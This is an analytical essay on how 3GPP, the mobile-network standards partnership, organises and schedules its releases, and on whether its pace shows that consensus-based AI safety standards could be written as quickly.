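# 3GPP's release schedule and what it shows about the speed of consensus standards, including standards for AI safety

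## What 3GPP is and what its speed is said to show

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the technical specifications that most of the world's mobile networks follow. They cover the handset, the radio base station and the core network behind it. Because manufacturers build from the same specifications, one company's phone works on another's equipment and keeps working abroad. Hundreds of organisations, many of them direct competitors, agree on the specifications by consensus and finish a new edition roughly every one to two years.

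That record is relevant to standards for artificial intelligence (AI), where a common complaint is that bodies which work by consensus cannot keep up with the technology. If rival companies can agree on something as intricate as a mobile network on a regular schedule, the complaint needs at least some qualification. How much depends on what 3GPP is and how it works.

### Founding and membership

Mobile telephony had split into competing standards before 3GPP existed. In *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015) trace the split to the second generation of networks, when Europe settled on a digital system called GSM while American industry developed a rival, CDMA, which shared the radio spectrum differently. (Two of the three authors worked at Qualcomm, which backed CDMA.) By the late 1990s the industry was planning a third generation, and standards bodies in Europe, Asia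 and North America began to discuss a joint specification.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) led the effort. According to 3GPP's *20 Years* (2018), ETSI's members backed the creation of a partnership in September 1998 with 92.6% of the vote, but a proposal to include the further development of GSM's core network failed with only 63.4%. A revised proposal, which left one of ETSI's own committees to maintain specifically European GSM features, passed with 94.5%. Five bodies signed the founding agreement in Copenhagen on 4 December 1998: ETSI, Japan's ARIB and TTC, South Korea's TTA and the American T1 committee. The first technical meetings opened three days later.

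3GPP's founding did not yet give the world a single standard. *Five Agree on 3G; Two Still Don't*, a report in the trade paper RCR Wireless News, described South Korea's participation as unexpected because the country was a stronghold of CDMA. A separate project with partly the same members, 3GPP2, later wrote a competing third-generation standard. China's CCSA has since joined 3GPP, India's TSDSI became the seventh partner in 2014, and ATIS has succeeded T1 as the American partner. The partners extended the work to the fourth and fifth generations, and in ETSI's *3GPP Commits to Develop 6G Specifications* (2023) they announced that 3GPP would write the specifications for the sixth.

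3GPP is not a legal entity. Under its rulebook, *Working Procedures* (2025), it is a collaboration between the seven standards bodies, and a company cannot join it directly. The company joins one of the seven and then registers as an "individual member" of 3GPP, which commits it to contribute to the work and to use the results as far as it can. *3GPP Newcomers "quick-start" guide* (Jain, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of member organisations as 857 on one slide and 796 on another. Network operators, equipment makers, service providers, ministries and regulators take part.

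Sixteen working groups draft the specifications. One deals with the physical layer of the radio link, another with security and privacy, and another with tests of whether a handset conforms to the specifications. Three plenary groups supervise the working groups and approve their output: one for radio access, one for services and overall architecture, and one for the core network and terminals. The plenaries meet every March, June, September and December, and the working groups meet in between. A coordination group above the plenaries meets about twice a year and formally adopts new projects.

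### From a proposal to a national standard

3GPP publishes its specifications in releases, numbered and dated sets that manufacturers can build to. Releases overlap, so engineers can design products to one release while delegates write the next.

New work enters a release as a study item or a work item. A study item is an approved investigation that ends in a report, while a work item is an approved project that ends in specification text, with requirements that a conforming product must meet. At least four member organisations must sign a proposal, and 3GPP expects them to contribute until the drafting ends.

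3GPP drafts its specifications in three stages, a method it took from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Stage 1 describes a service from the user's point of view. Stage 2 sets out the architecture, meaning which parts of the network do what and what information they exchange. Stage 3 defines the detailed protocols. For a feature that lets two nearby phones connect directly, Stage 1 would describe what the two users can do, Stage 2 would set out which parts of the system find and authorise the phones, and Stage 3 would define the messages and their format.

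Companies argue for their preferred solutions in written contributions, which the working groups discuss and send back for revision. According to Baron and colleagues, the plenary can approve a specification and put it under change control once it is about 80% complete. Anyone who then wants to alter it must submit a change request, a formal proposal that marks the exact wording to change, gives the reason and names the one release it applies to. Jain and colleagues count 17,759 approved change requests in 2023, up from 8,022 in 2013. The process is formal because manufacturers implement the specifications almost in parallel with the writing, so changes have to go through quickly and leave a clear record. *Why anybody writes a standard down*, a chapter of an online course on standards procedure, takes this explanation from 3GPP's own working methods.

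After a freeze, a release may take corrections but no new functions. The plenaries freeze the three stages in order. 3GPP's *Releases* warns developers to expect a considerable number of refinements and corrections for at least two years after a release's end date.

At each of these steps the groups try to decide by consensus, which 3GPP's rules define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. In a working group, any delegate may object to a contribution, and its author must then negotiate with the objector and return with a new version. If this fails, the rules permit a vote, so delegates negotiate knowing that a vote is possible.

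A finished 3GPP specification becomes a formal standard only when one of the seven regional and national bodies converts it into its own document through its normal procedures. All seven have undertaken to do so promptly, and the rulebook discourages changes to the technical content. In Europe, according to UKTIN's *Background and Scope*, 3GPP specifications are ETSI standards. Even then, nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

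### The argument from 3GPP to AI safety

An AI safety standard is an agreed document on how to assess, limit or report the risks of AI systems. For example, ISO/IEC 23894, issued in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives organisations guidance on managing AI risks, including harmful bias. It deals with how organisations act, whereas a Stage 3 specification from 3GPP deals with the messages machines send each other.

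ISO and IEC define a standard as, among other things, a document "established by consensus", so any doubt about the speed of consensus falls on formal AI standards as a class. The argument from 3GPP is a reply to that doubt, and it has four steps:

1. Formal standards bodies work by consensus, and consensus is too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI.
2. 3GPP works by consensus, and it delivers a new release every 15 to 24 months.
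3. So slowness is not inherent in consensus.
4. So AI safety standards could arrive as quickly, if the people who write them organised the work as 3GPP does.

Real critics hold a more careful view than the opponent's view stated in the first step. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their test case. The interviewees thought well of the established international bodies but saw them struggling with the speed and complexity of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave detailed specifications at the leading edge to newer, more agile institutions. Besides consensus, they list low adoption, uneven participation and disputes over values as causes of the trouble, none of which a quicker procedure alone would fix.

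Step 3 is the weak conclusion that quick consensus is possible. One body that really does decide quickly and by consensus, however unusual it is, would be enough to refute the claim that consensus must be slow. It would not refute the claim that consensus is usually slow.

Both of its premises can still be challenged. Since 3GPP can hold a vote, a sceptic may ask how much of the agreement is voluntary. 3GPP's reputation for speed also depends on the comparison. The figure of 15 to 24 months is for one release, which adds to what is already there. A whole generation takes far longer; Baron and colleagues say that the third-generation standards took shape over almost a decade. Nokia, which makes network equipment, even offers 3GPP as an example of slowness, writing that bodies like it "operate on longer timelines" when they turn general AI guidelines into detailed specifications for telecoms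 networks. But this is a passing remark from one vendor, without measurements.

Step 4, the strong conclusion, is that the pace can be reproduced for AI safety. This does not follow from step 3, because it also depends on why 3GPP is quick and on whether AI safety standards share those causes or could acquire them. Another body could copy 3GPP's calendar and meeting rules if those explain its pace, but there may be nothing to copy if 3GPP is quick because a phone is useless on a network it cannot connect to. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, companies need little encouragement to agree on standards that make their products work together, while standards against harm typically need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. A release cycle of up to two years would also have to be short enough for AI, even if it is short for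 a standards body.

So a single good example supports the weak conclusion, but it gives little reason to accept the strong one without an explanation of why the example worked.

### Galmar's proposal

Bruno Galmar's essay *Achieving Global AI Governance*, published in the journal Global Policy in 2024, proposes 3GPP as an example for AI. Galmar read 3GPP specifications as a junior engineer working on third-generation phones from 2003 to 2005, and now teaches at National Central University in Taiwan. He wrote the essay before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, while the French government was calling for a worldwide body to govern AI. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, had observed that global governance is historically hard to establish, and had named open-source software as a case where it worked. Galmar adds 3GPP as another. He asks why AI should not follow 3GPP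 if the aim is to deploy it across the world as mobile phones were. He suggests that 3GPP's partner bodies could lead on technical standards, and notes that a joint ISO and IEC committee already writes some.

He is impressed by 3GPP's worldwide reach but says almost nothing about how long its releases take, so his essay supports the idea of 3GPP as a model but not the strong conclusion about speed. When he discusses pace, near the end, he worries instead that dealing fully with the risks of AI could slow its deployment, and that some governments may hesitate for that reason.

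He also has a serious reservation about his own model. He recalls that when the industry rolled out second- and third-generation phones, the public worried about electromagnetic radiation, and safety guidelines dealt with it. He remembers no documents that assessed risks to society. Compulsive smartphone use came later. He now sees it among his students, and he thinks engineers may have contributed to it unintentionally by working to make the service seamless. He does not put all the blame on the mobile industry, but he expects that a 3GPP for AI with as little input from civil society would cause its own social problems, some of which AI scientists have already foreseen.

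His evidence is one engineer's memory, which cannot show that a wider membership would have foreseen the problem. He did not foresee it himself. He also wrongly describes 3GPP's "Market Representation Partners" as the representatives of operators and manufacturers. Under the rulebook, these partners are organisations invited to advise on what the market requires, and the companies take part in the technical work as individual members. Anyone may read 3GPP's specifications and meeting documents, but only members may attend meetings and contribute, and members commit to working on the specifications.

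Still, 3GPP's rules support part of his point. Where a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP includes it in the specifications as an option, and the technical groups "should not debate" whether it belongs there. Delegates therefore don't have to make these public policy decisions, which presumably saves them a good deal of time. People writing an AI safety standard are worse placed, because a large part of their job is to specify which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. They would have to settle such questions among themselves or wait for governments to do it.

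## How fast 3GPP is, measured in four ways

The argument from 3GPP relies on the claim that it delivers a new release every 15 to 24 months. That figure is the interval between the end of one release and the end of the next. It leaves out how long each release takes from start to finish, how long engineers keep correcting it, and how long operators need to deploy it. 3GPP does well on the interval but is much slower on the other three measures, which matter at least as much to anyone who hopes to copy it.

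### The interval between releases

A release ends at its final freeze, the code freeze, when 3GPP fixes the machine-readable formats of the messages that phones and networks exchange. 3GPP publishes the end dates of Releases 15 to 20. Release 21 will contain the first specifications for the sixth generation of mobile networks (6G), and the plenaries agreed on its dates in Singapore in June 2026. Lipford (2026), writing for the US agency that represents emergency services at 3GPP, lists the date of each stage in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*. Qualcomm (2026) gives the same end date.

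| Release | End date | Months since the previous release ended |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | June 2019 | – |
| 16 | July 2020 | 13 |
| 17 | June 2022 | 23 |
| 18 | June 2024 | 24 |
| 19 | December 2025 | 18 |
| 20 | June 2027 (planned) | 18 |
| 21 | March 2029 (planned) | 21 |

The six intervals average 19.5 months. The four completed intervals also average 19.5, so the figure does not depend on 3GPP keeping to its plans for 2027 and 2029.

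The 13 months between Release 15's official end date and Release 16 make 3GPP look faster than it was. Devopedia's *3GPP Release* describes how 3GPP delivered Release 15, the first fifth-generation (5G) release, in three parts. The first part let operators add 5G radio to an existing 4G network. The second specified "standalone" 5G, a complete network with its own core. The third, called the late drop, added more ways of moving from 4G to 5G. The official end date is that of the late drop, but 3GPP had approved standalone 5G about a year earlier, in June 2018, according to SDxCentral (2018). An engineer who already had the standalone specifications therefore waited about two years for Release 16.

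All four releases that ended between 2019 and 2024 missed an earlier target. In December 2018 the radio plenary delayed the late drop of Release 15 by three months. Its chairman, Balazs Bertenyi, explained that delegates had concentrated on making the specifications for the first 5G networks stable and compatible (Converge Digest, *3GPP delays schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specs by 3 months*, 2018). A participant quoted in Land Mobile's *3GPP Release 15 final freeze delayed by three months* described a "massive work overload". To make room, the plenaries also delayed Release 16 by three months, to June 2020.

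Then the pandemic stopped the meetings. In March 2020 the plenaries postponed the Stage 3 freeze of Release 16 by another three months but left its code freeze in June, according to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*. They had an outside deadline, because 3GPP was about to submit its 5G system to the ITU for recognition. Stage 3 normally freezes one or two plenaries (three to six months) before a release ends, to leave time for the coding. In Release 16 both freezes fell on 3 July 2020, so the delegates kept the end date to within a few days by giving up that time.

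Release 17 slipped furthest. The plenaries approved its content in December 2019, with the code freeze due in September 2021. In March 2020 they moved the freeze to December 2021, according to Telecompaper's *3GPP delays next 5G standards by 3 months* (2020), and at the end of the year they moved it again, to June 2022. The work therefore took 30 months instead of 21. 3GPP's *Release 17 timeline agreed* attributes the second delay to the loss of face-to-face meetings. Between online sessions, delegates had to settle issues they would once have settled in person, and traffic in the busiest groups could peak at over 1,000 emails a day.

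3GPP did not cut features to save time, and Qualcomm's *Just in* (2022) reported that the scope of Release 17 stayed largely intact. The last schedule, agreed in December 2020, assumed that delegates would meet in person again in the second half of 2021. They did not do so until June 2022, but they still finished the release on schedule.

Release 18 was also three months late. 3GPP had announced a code freeze for March 2024. In December 2022, the radio plenary moved it to June 2024 to match the core network groups, according to *Summary Report from 3GPP plenaries (mainly RAN) #98e* by NEC's delegate van der Veen. The release ended in June 2024.

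3GPP is less punctual than its reputation suggests. But three of the four delays lasted three months, the time between plenaries, and the fourth came when 3GPP could not hold the large meetings it relies on. Even with the delays, the longest interval was two years.

### How long one release takes

Release 20 reportedly opened on 14 March 2024 and should end on 18 June 2027, 39 months later. The opening date comes from *3GPP Details 20 Mobile Telecommunications Releases, Including Open Release 21*, a summary of 3GPP's portal by the news aggregator StreamingMeme. The summary also lists 4 November 2025 as the opening date of Release 21, which would make that release about 40 months long.

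3GPP dates a release from the approval of its first work item, but it calls this date "somewhat approximate" because groups often carry unfinished items over from the previous release. A narrower measure begins when the plenaries approve the content of the radio work. By this measure, Releases 17 and 18 each took 30 months, and Release 21 should take 24. Devopedia gives a similar figure of about two and a half years, preceded by up to 12 months of working out what the release should contain. Drafting therefore takes two to two and a half years, and the whole process takes more than three.

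The interval between releases is easy to confuse with the time spent working on one. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026), written by the current chair of the services and architecture plenary and a former chair of the radio plenary, describes the 5G part of that release as "18-month". But the paper's chart shows this work running from 2024 to June 2027. The 18 months seem to be counted from the end of Release 19.

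Both numbers can be right because releases overlap. If a release ends every 18 months and each one stays open for 39 months, the average number open at any time is 39 ÷ 18, or about 2.2. In June 2026 two were open, Releases 20 and 21. For five weeks at the end of 2025 there were three, because Release 21 opened before Release 19 ended.

Releases can overlap because each is developed in three stages. The working group responsible for Stage 1 finished its requirements for the 5G part of Release 20 in June 2025 and could then concentrate on 6G. A year later, other groups were still working on the architecture and protocols for those 5G features. Lipford notes that studies in the core network groups typically follow the architecture work by about six months. But many of the same people work on successive releases, which limits the overlap and means a late release can delay the next one. In September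 2021 the plenaries agreed to start full work on Release 18 only after the functional freeze of Release 17, according to 3GPP's *Rel-17 a Priority as F2F time proves elusive*.

For someone with a new idea, the important date is the one on which a release stops accepting new requirements. Release 20 froze Stage 1 for its 5G features in June 2025, 24 months before its code freeze. Suppose a company thought of a new service just before that date. At best it would have finished specifications two years later. If it thought of the service just after, it would have to wait for Release 21, whose code freeze is 45 months away from June 2025. Ideas that arrive at random between those two points wait about 34 months on average. That is nearly three years, although the interval between the two releases is only 21 months. (Exceptions can shorten the wait for an item that narrowly misses a freeze.)

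A new generation takes longer still, because 3GPP spreads it over two releases. Delegates held their first workshop on uses for 6G in Rotterdam in May 2024. The 6G work in Release 20 produces only reports. One study of service requirements, with more than 200 use cases, ended in March 2026, and the main study of the architecture was about half complete three months later. The binding specifications come in Release 21:

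- March 2027: Stage 1 freezes, and the plenaries approve the overall content.
- June 2028: the architecture freezes.
- December 2028: the protocols freeze.
- March 2029: the code freezes.

The code freeze came 58 months, or almost five years, after the workshop. 4G took about as long. Devopedia dates the start of the 4G project to December 2004 and the first release to 2008, while Baron and colleagues date its publication to 2009.

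### How long the text keeps changing

3GPP estimates that the corrections continue for at least two years after the end date. Test specifications, and specifications for operating and maintaining a network, may lag "by some considerable time".

Release 17 was unfinished when it ended. Van der Veen (2022) reported in *3GPP RAN Plenary Debrief June 2022* that the plenaries had frozen the code even though that month's version was "not fully implementable". Three months earlier, they had frozen the protocols and most of the radio functions with 92 exceptions, each allowing a group to finish one item late. Seventeen were still open in June, and the plenaries extended them by three months. In December 2022, the radio groups still had not finished the performance requirements for two features, one of them satellite connection.

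The longest record of corrections comes from Baron and colleagues, who collected 152,854 change requests submitted between November 1994 and September 2012. They classified them by 3GPP's own categories:

| Type of change request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essential correction | 88,050 | 58% |
| Correction carried over from an earlier release | 26,950 | 18% |
| Addition of a feature | 24,396 | 16% |
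| Change to how a feature works | 5,829 | 4% |
| Editorial change | 2,056 | 1% |
| Type not recorded | 5,573 | 4% |

An essential correction fixes text that would make the system work wrongly, or that two manufacturers could read differently, leaving their products unable to connect. It may also fix a mismatch between the three stages or an earlier change entered incorrectly. A carried-over correction makes the same fix in a later release of the specification. Delegates submitted 3.6 essential corrections for every request to add a feature.

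These numbers establish that most formal changes to mobile specifications are repairs, but they do not measure how many errors remained after a freeze. Change control begins before a specification is complete, which means many of the corrections will have come before the release ended. The plenaries agreed to only 52% of the requests, and 28% were drafts that a later revision replaced. The records also begin with requests about GSM, four years before 3GPP existed.

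Figures from June 2026 are better evidence of changes after a freeze. WhatTheSpec's *Release planning*, an independent guide to the plenary for services and architecture, counts the change requests put to that month's meeting. There were 143 for Release 19, which had ended six months earlier, 36 for Release 18, which had ended two years earlier, and 7 for Release 17, which had ended four years earlier. The count covers only one of the three plenaries at one meeting, but the pattern of many corrections in the first months and a few much later fits 3GPP's own warning. At the same meeting, the plenary urged care with changes to frozen releases, "especially given the existing commercial deployments".

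Tests can take even longer than corrections. According to Lipford, the group that writes conformance tests for handsets approved five new projects in 2026 to write tests for emergency-service features of Release 18, two years after that release had ended.

Corrections are partly a sign that the process works, because manufacturers who build early find errors that nobody would notice by reading the specifications. Equipment makers can tolerate these corrections, but a regulator who wants to cite a fixed text, or a laboratory that needs a complete set of tests, would be wise to allow two years after a release's end date. For Release 20, that means the middle of 2029, more than five years after it opened.

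### How long until people use it

New generations of mobile networks arrive about once a decade, and Fierce Network's *Release 17 clears 3GPP, setting stage for 5G Advanced* assumes the same pace for 6G. The first 4G release dates from 2008 or 2009, 3GPP approved standalone 5G in 2018, and the first 6G release should be finished in 2029. The releases in between extend an existing generation. Release 20, for example, is the sixth release of 5G, according to Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* (2026).

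Deployment adds more years, and standalone 5G has spread slowly. In mid-2026, eight years after 3GPP approved it, ATIS, the American partner in 3GPP, was promoting a "practical roadmap" for deploying it in North America, judging by a headline that StreamingMeme carried. The headline is weak evidence because it gives no count of networks, but it suggests that deployment in the region was still incomplete.

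Operators decide when to buy new equipment, so 3GPP does not control this part of the timetable. In 2022, an industry source would not tell Fierce Network when Release 17 would reach commercial devices and networks, because the date depended on market demand, among other things. Operators can also move early. By December 2018, six months after 3GPP approved standalone 5G, delegates were already stabilising the specifications for the first 5G deployments.

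Blaming 3GPP's drafting procedure for the slow spread of standalone 5G would therefore be unfair. The lag is still a reason to doubt that AI safety standards could take effect as fast as 3GPP issues releases, because a safety standard reduces no risk until companies follow it.

### Is that fast for a standards body?

ISO, which publishes many of the existing AI standards jointly with IEC, lets a committee choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from approving a project to publishing the standard. The nearest equivalent at 3GPP is the time from approving a release's content to its code freeze, which is 24 to 30 months. 3GPP's speed is ordinary by this measure, and an ISO committee that kept to an 18-month schedule would finish sooner.

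But 3GPP produces far more in that time. An ISO project normally produces one document, while Baron and colleagues counted over 1,000 specifications in the latest 4G release they studied, all of which had to work together. 3GPP also revisits its specifications much sooner. ISO requires a review of a published standard at least every five years, which may leave it unchanged, while 3GPP finishes a new release about every 20 months.

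The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Wi-Fi standards, works on a subject closer to 3GPP's. It approved the project for 802.11ax, the amendment sold as Wi-Fi 6, in March 2014 and the finished text in February 2021, almost seven years later. Because 802.11ax introduced a new generation of Wi-Fi, it is fairer to compare it with a new mobile generation, which takes 3GPP four to five years. 3GPP is faster by this measure, but one amendment is not enough to judge the IEEE as a whole.

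3GPP is fast in how often it publishes and how much it publishes at once. That is an achievement for a body that works by consensus, and it supports the weak conclusion that consensus need not be slow. It is less evidence that such a body can respond quickly to something new, because requirements freeze about two years before the code does, and delegates have to judge what the industry will need by then.

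3GPP's members have an advantage in planning for future equipment, because it will follow the specifications they write. People writing an AI safety standard would have to predict systems that others are designing, in a field where developers release new models every few months.

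## How the work is fitted to a fixed date

When work runs late, 3GPP's rules favour doing less over taking more time or finding more people. Under ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), which reproduces 3GPP's manual, the plenaries should keep to a freeze date "insofar as is possible", even if they have to leave out planned features. Those features wait for the next release. Unfinished test specifications do not delay the freeze.

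The working groups estimate how long the desired features will take, and the plenaries use those estimates to calculate a target date. The date should then stay fixed, and features should be cut if necessary. The manual allows one exception, which is that the plenaries may prefer to delay the freeze if so many important features are late that the release would contain little new.

3GPP usually keeps to its fixed dates, but it sometimes moves them. When the pandemic held up Release 17, the plenaries moved the dates and kept the content, although the manual recommends keeping the dates and cutting content. They may have kept the content because cutting it would have meant renegotiating a deal between hundreds of companies by email.

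Fixed releases are useful because companies buy and sell equipment by release. An operator cannot order a network built to "the current state of about four thousand documents", as WhatTheSpec's *What a Release is, and what freezing one costs* puts it. It needs a named set that will stay the same. A freeze also keeps out new functions because products built before and after an addition might not work together.

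### Choosing the content

Companies first present their ideas at workshops, and the plenaries then spend months deciding what the release will contain. 3GPP described this bargaining in its magazine in May 2022, when early topics for Release 19 were coming in. The first ideas are often too big for a single release, so each company has to decide which parts of its proposal matter most. It also has to find allies. According to the article, the shortage of time pushes companies from different industries towards general-purpose functions they can all use, such as network slicing, which divides one physical network into several separate virtual ones. This is 3GPP's own account, but it admits that the process is "often painful".

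The plenaries then approve a list of projects for the release, called the package. Each project needs a precise scope, an estimated schedule, a named manager (called a rapporteur) and at least four supporting members. A major project easily meets that minimum. In December 2024 the radio plenary approved a 6G study that 56 companies had signed, according to Converge Digest's *3GPP Approves 6G Study Item, Advancing Global Standardization Efforts*.

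If nobody knows whether an idea is feasible, the work begins with a study, and a work item follows if the results are good. To estimate how long a feature will take, the groups break it into parts that each belong to one piece of the system, and then into tasks small enough for a single working group to schedule. They then add up the estimates for the tasks.

A feature should also be "more or less self-contained", an optional extra for operators and manufacturers. The fixed date depends heavily on this, because the plenary can then remove a late feature and still have a release that works, instead of delaying the others.

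### From the first stage to the code freeze

The three stages freeze in order, but work on them overlaps, so delegates writing protocols often work from an architecture that is still changing. 3GPP therefore sets a checkpoint, shortly before the architecture freeze, at which at least 80% of the architecture work should be complete. For the 5G part of Release 20, Jain and Chen give June 2026 for the checkpoint and September 2026 for full completion. The three months in between presumably give the plenary time to deal with problem features while the protocol groups work on the stable parts.

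Rapporteurs report progress to the plenary throughout a project. On the form 3GPP used for radio projects in 2022, the rapporteur gives the percentage complete and colours it to show whether the project is on schedule, behind or critically behind. If the project is critically behind, the plenary has to intervene.

The functional freeze comes when the groups have defined every new feature and written the functions it needs into the specifications. After that, the plenaries normally accept only essential corrections, but a plenary can admit a new function if it agrees by consensus that the case is exceptional.

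Delegates spend the last three months before the code freeze checking the machine-readable formats, including the configuration messages sent between phones and base stations. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* describes this quarter as one of "extensive reviewing and correcting".

### When a feature is late

A working group with an unfinished feature has two choices under the current manual, reproduced in WhatTheSpec's *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0*. The first is to ask for an exception, if the group needs only a few more months, generally no more than two plenary cycles. It has to give the plenary enough information to judge the request, and it promises to prioritize the late work. Groups can rely heavily on exceptions, as they did at the freeze of Release 17, when there were 92.

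The plenary can also drop the unfinished part of a feature or move it to a later release, if the rest of the feature works without it. The group may then have to remove text it has already added to the specifications, so that no incomplete function remains.

Postponement is easier to accept because, as delegates say, "There is always a next Release". 3GPP's article recommends building a complex feature in steps, with a limited version in one release and a broader one in the next. One feature built this way lets phones relay a connection for other phones. Release 19 allowed a single relay, and Release 20 allows up to two more in the chain, according to Lipford.

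The promise of a next release helps only if people believe it. Setting dates early makes it more believable. Under the manual, the plenaries are to propose dates for the next release when they freeze the architecture of the current one. They agreed the dates of Release 21 in June 2026, a year before Release 20 was due to end. A company that gave way over a feature that month knew when its next chance would come and that the delay would be 21 months, from one code freeze to the next. Without that date, it would have had more reason to hold out, though nobody seems to have measured how much this affects delegates' behaviour.

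It is much weaker for choices that manufacturers build into hardware. A company that loses the argument over the basic shape of the 6G radio signal can't expect 3GPP to replace the signal 21 months later, and may have to wait about ten years for the next generation.

Postponing unfinished work raises a different problem for AI safety standards. When 3GPP postpones a feature, customers go without a service they never had. If the people writing an AI safety standard postponed an unfinished test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer could comply fully with the published standard without checking for that danger. Fixed dates could still work, but the standard's writers would have to decide in advance which parts can wait and state what the published version leaves out.

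### Rationing the meetings

Delegates can discuss only a limited amount in a week, so 3GPP divides meeting time into time units and allots a number of them to each project. In recent releases, the working group for architecture has planned on 36 time units per meeting, according to 3GPP (2025). If twelve projects had three units each, the group could give one of them a fourth only by taking it from another. 3GPP therefore asks each rapporteur, in the status reports, whether the project's allotment needs to change.

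The same group also limits paperwork by setting a quota of technical documents for each time unit. In November 2022, when its Release 18 studies were between 70% and 100% complete, an article in 3GPP's magazine credited the progress to this quota, careful planning and the "outstanding effort" of the participants, so the effect of the quota alone is unknown.

3GPP particularly needed to ration time in Release 20, because the release contains both new 5G features and the first technical studies of 6G. Qualcomm describes two principles that 3GPP adopted to protect the 5G work. First, the 5G projects had to receive enough time units to produce meaningful improvements. Second, no 5G study could last the whole release, so a group could not spend all of Release 20 studying a 5G feature and leave its specification to Release 21.

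Even with quotas, delegates do not take up every document, and the minutes mark some contributions as "not treated". Qualcomm warns against taking this as evidence that good ideas are lost for lack of time. Groups routinely mark technical contributions "noted" or "not treated" even when they use the ideas in them, because much of the discussion happens outside the written process and a moderator or editor gathers up what has been agreed. The point is fair, although Qualcomm holds many patents on this technology and has an interest in how people count contributions.

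### Release 21 as an example

3GPP began planning the 6G release by setting a deadline for choosing its dates. In 2024, the plenaries agreed to settle the schedule by the end of June 2026 and to set the code freeze no earlier than March 2029, according to *6G Timeline*, a personal website that reproduces the agreement. They agreed the schedule in June 2026, the last month allowed, and chose March 2029, the earliest date allowed, for the code freeze.

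| Date | Milestone | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Stage 1 freeze and package approval | The services 6G must support, and the projects in the release |
| March 2028 | Architecture checkpoint | 80% of the architecture |
| June 2028 | Architecture freeze (Stage 2) | Which parts of the network do what |
| September 2028 | Physical layer freeze | How devices and base stations send and receive radio signals |
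| December 2028 | Protocol freeze (Stage 3) | The messages between devices and networks |
| March 2029 | Code freeze | The machine-readable form of those messages |

The date for the physical layer comes from Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard*, and the rest from Lipford.

Most of the work before March 2027 is study. In June 2026 the physical-layer group's study of 6G radio was about 39% complete. Ericsson expects the technical studies to end in the first or second quarter of 2027, so some will still be running when the plenaries approve the package. The core network groups, whose work builds on the architecture, aim to finish their first protocol studies in September 2027.

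The approval in March 2027 is therefore only partly final. Guy Daniels, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026), calls the radio package "a placeholder" because three of the radio groups will settle the content of their part three months later. He sees this as deliberate. It allows the physical-layer group to start drafting in the second quarter of 2027 and the other three in the third. Each group then has six quarters to specify its share of a new generation.

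That would be very little time if every question were still open, so 3GPP settled some of them early. Before the radio study began, delegates identified the choices that would most affect hardware and architecture, and set a target of June 2026 for making them. By then they had agreed on the basic waveforms (the shape of the radio signal), the range of bandwidths and the structure of the radio frames. They had also agreed to reuse most of 5G's channel codes, which protect data against transmission errors.

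Reusing earlier work makes a date much easier to keep. Qualcomm describes the guiding principle as keeping what works in 5G and extending it only where delegates can demonstrate measurable gains. 3GPP can expect to specify a new generation of radio in six quarters partly because it is building on 5G.

### The deadlines outside 3GPP

3GPP sets its own dates and can move them, as it did for Release 17. Release 21's dates are harder to move because other organisations have planned around them.

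The most important is the ITU, which calls 6G "IMT-2030". IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP 5D Timeline for submission, evaluation process & consensus building* describes how one of the ITU's working parties sets minimum performance requirements and evaluation criteria, invites organisations to submit radio technologies, has them evaluated and builds consensus on the result. Successful technologies become part of an ITU recommendation. 3GPP plans to submit Release 21 before 2030, and says that a code freeze by March 2029 will have the specifications ready before the submission window.

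Release 16, which 3GPP needed for its 5G submission, ended almost on time despite the pandemic, while Release 17, which had no such submission waiting for it, slipped by nine months. This is what one would expect if an outside deadline helps people focus on finishing, but two releases cannot prove it, especially since the pandemic disrupted far more of Release 17 than of Release 16.

The ITU's process covers only the radio part of the system. 3GPP did not submit its 5G core network to the ITU and relied on partners such as ETSI and ATIS to publish it as a standard. IEEE ComSoc expects 3GPP to do the same for 6G. But because Release 21 has a single code freeze, the core network groups must meet the same date as the radio groups.

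The ITU also decides which frequencies 6G may use. Its next World Radiocommunication Conference opens in Shanghai on 18 October 2027, when 3GPP's radio groups will be in the middle of drafting.

Commercial plans add to the pressure on 3GPP to meet its March 2029 date, because more companies would complain if it were missed. Ericsson expects the first commercial 6G systems in 2030, and Qualcomm tells device makers that the agreed dates give them "a concrete planning horizon". The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for connecting parts of a base station from different vendors, has committed to 3GPP's timeline. Its 6G work may finish three to six months later, and Ericsson warns that products built to its specifications could reach the market late if the two schedules diverge.

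An AI safety standards body could announce a date as easily as 3GPP does, but it would find it harder to get others to depend on that date. When nobody depends on a date, postponing it has very few consequences.

### Release 15 and the single drop

Release 15 was a compromise between holding the date and cutting the content. 3GPP issued it in three parts, called drops, as each was ready, so operators could start selling 5G before the specifications for a complete 5G system existed. The retrospective *3GPP Evolution from 5G to 6G* (2024) dates the start of 3GPP's 5G work to a workshop in September 2015. Standalone 5G, the second drop, came less than three years later.

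The early drop met a demand, but stabilising the first specifications delayed the third drop, which in turn delayed Release 16. The drops also made it less clear what a release date means. The retrospective, for example, treats Release 15 as complete in June 2018, a year before its official end.

Ericsson has a more serious complaint, which is that the first form of 5G delayed more advanced services by connecting phones to the old 4G core instead of the 5G core those services need. It calls this a mistake and says 3GPP has designed 6G as a standalone system from the start to avoid repeating it. Ericsson's count, as reported in Market Business News' *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*, supports the complaint. By early 2026 some 390 providers had launched commercial 5G, but only a little over 90 had introduced standalone 5G.

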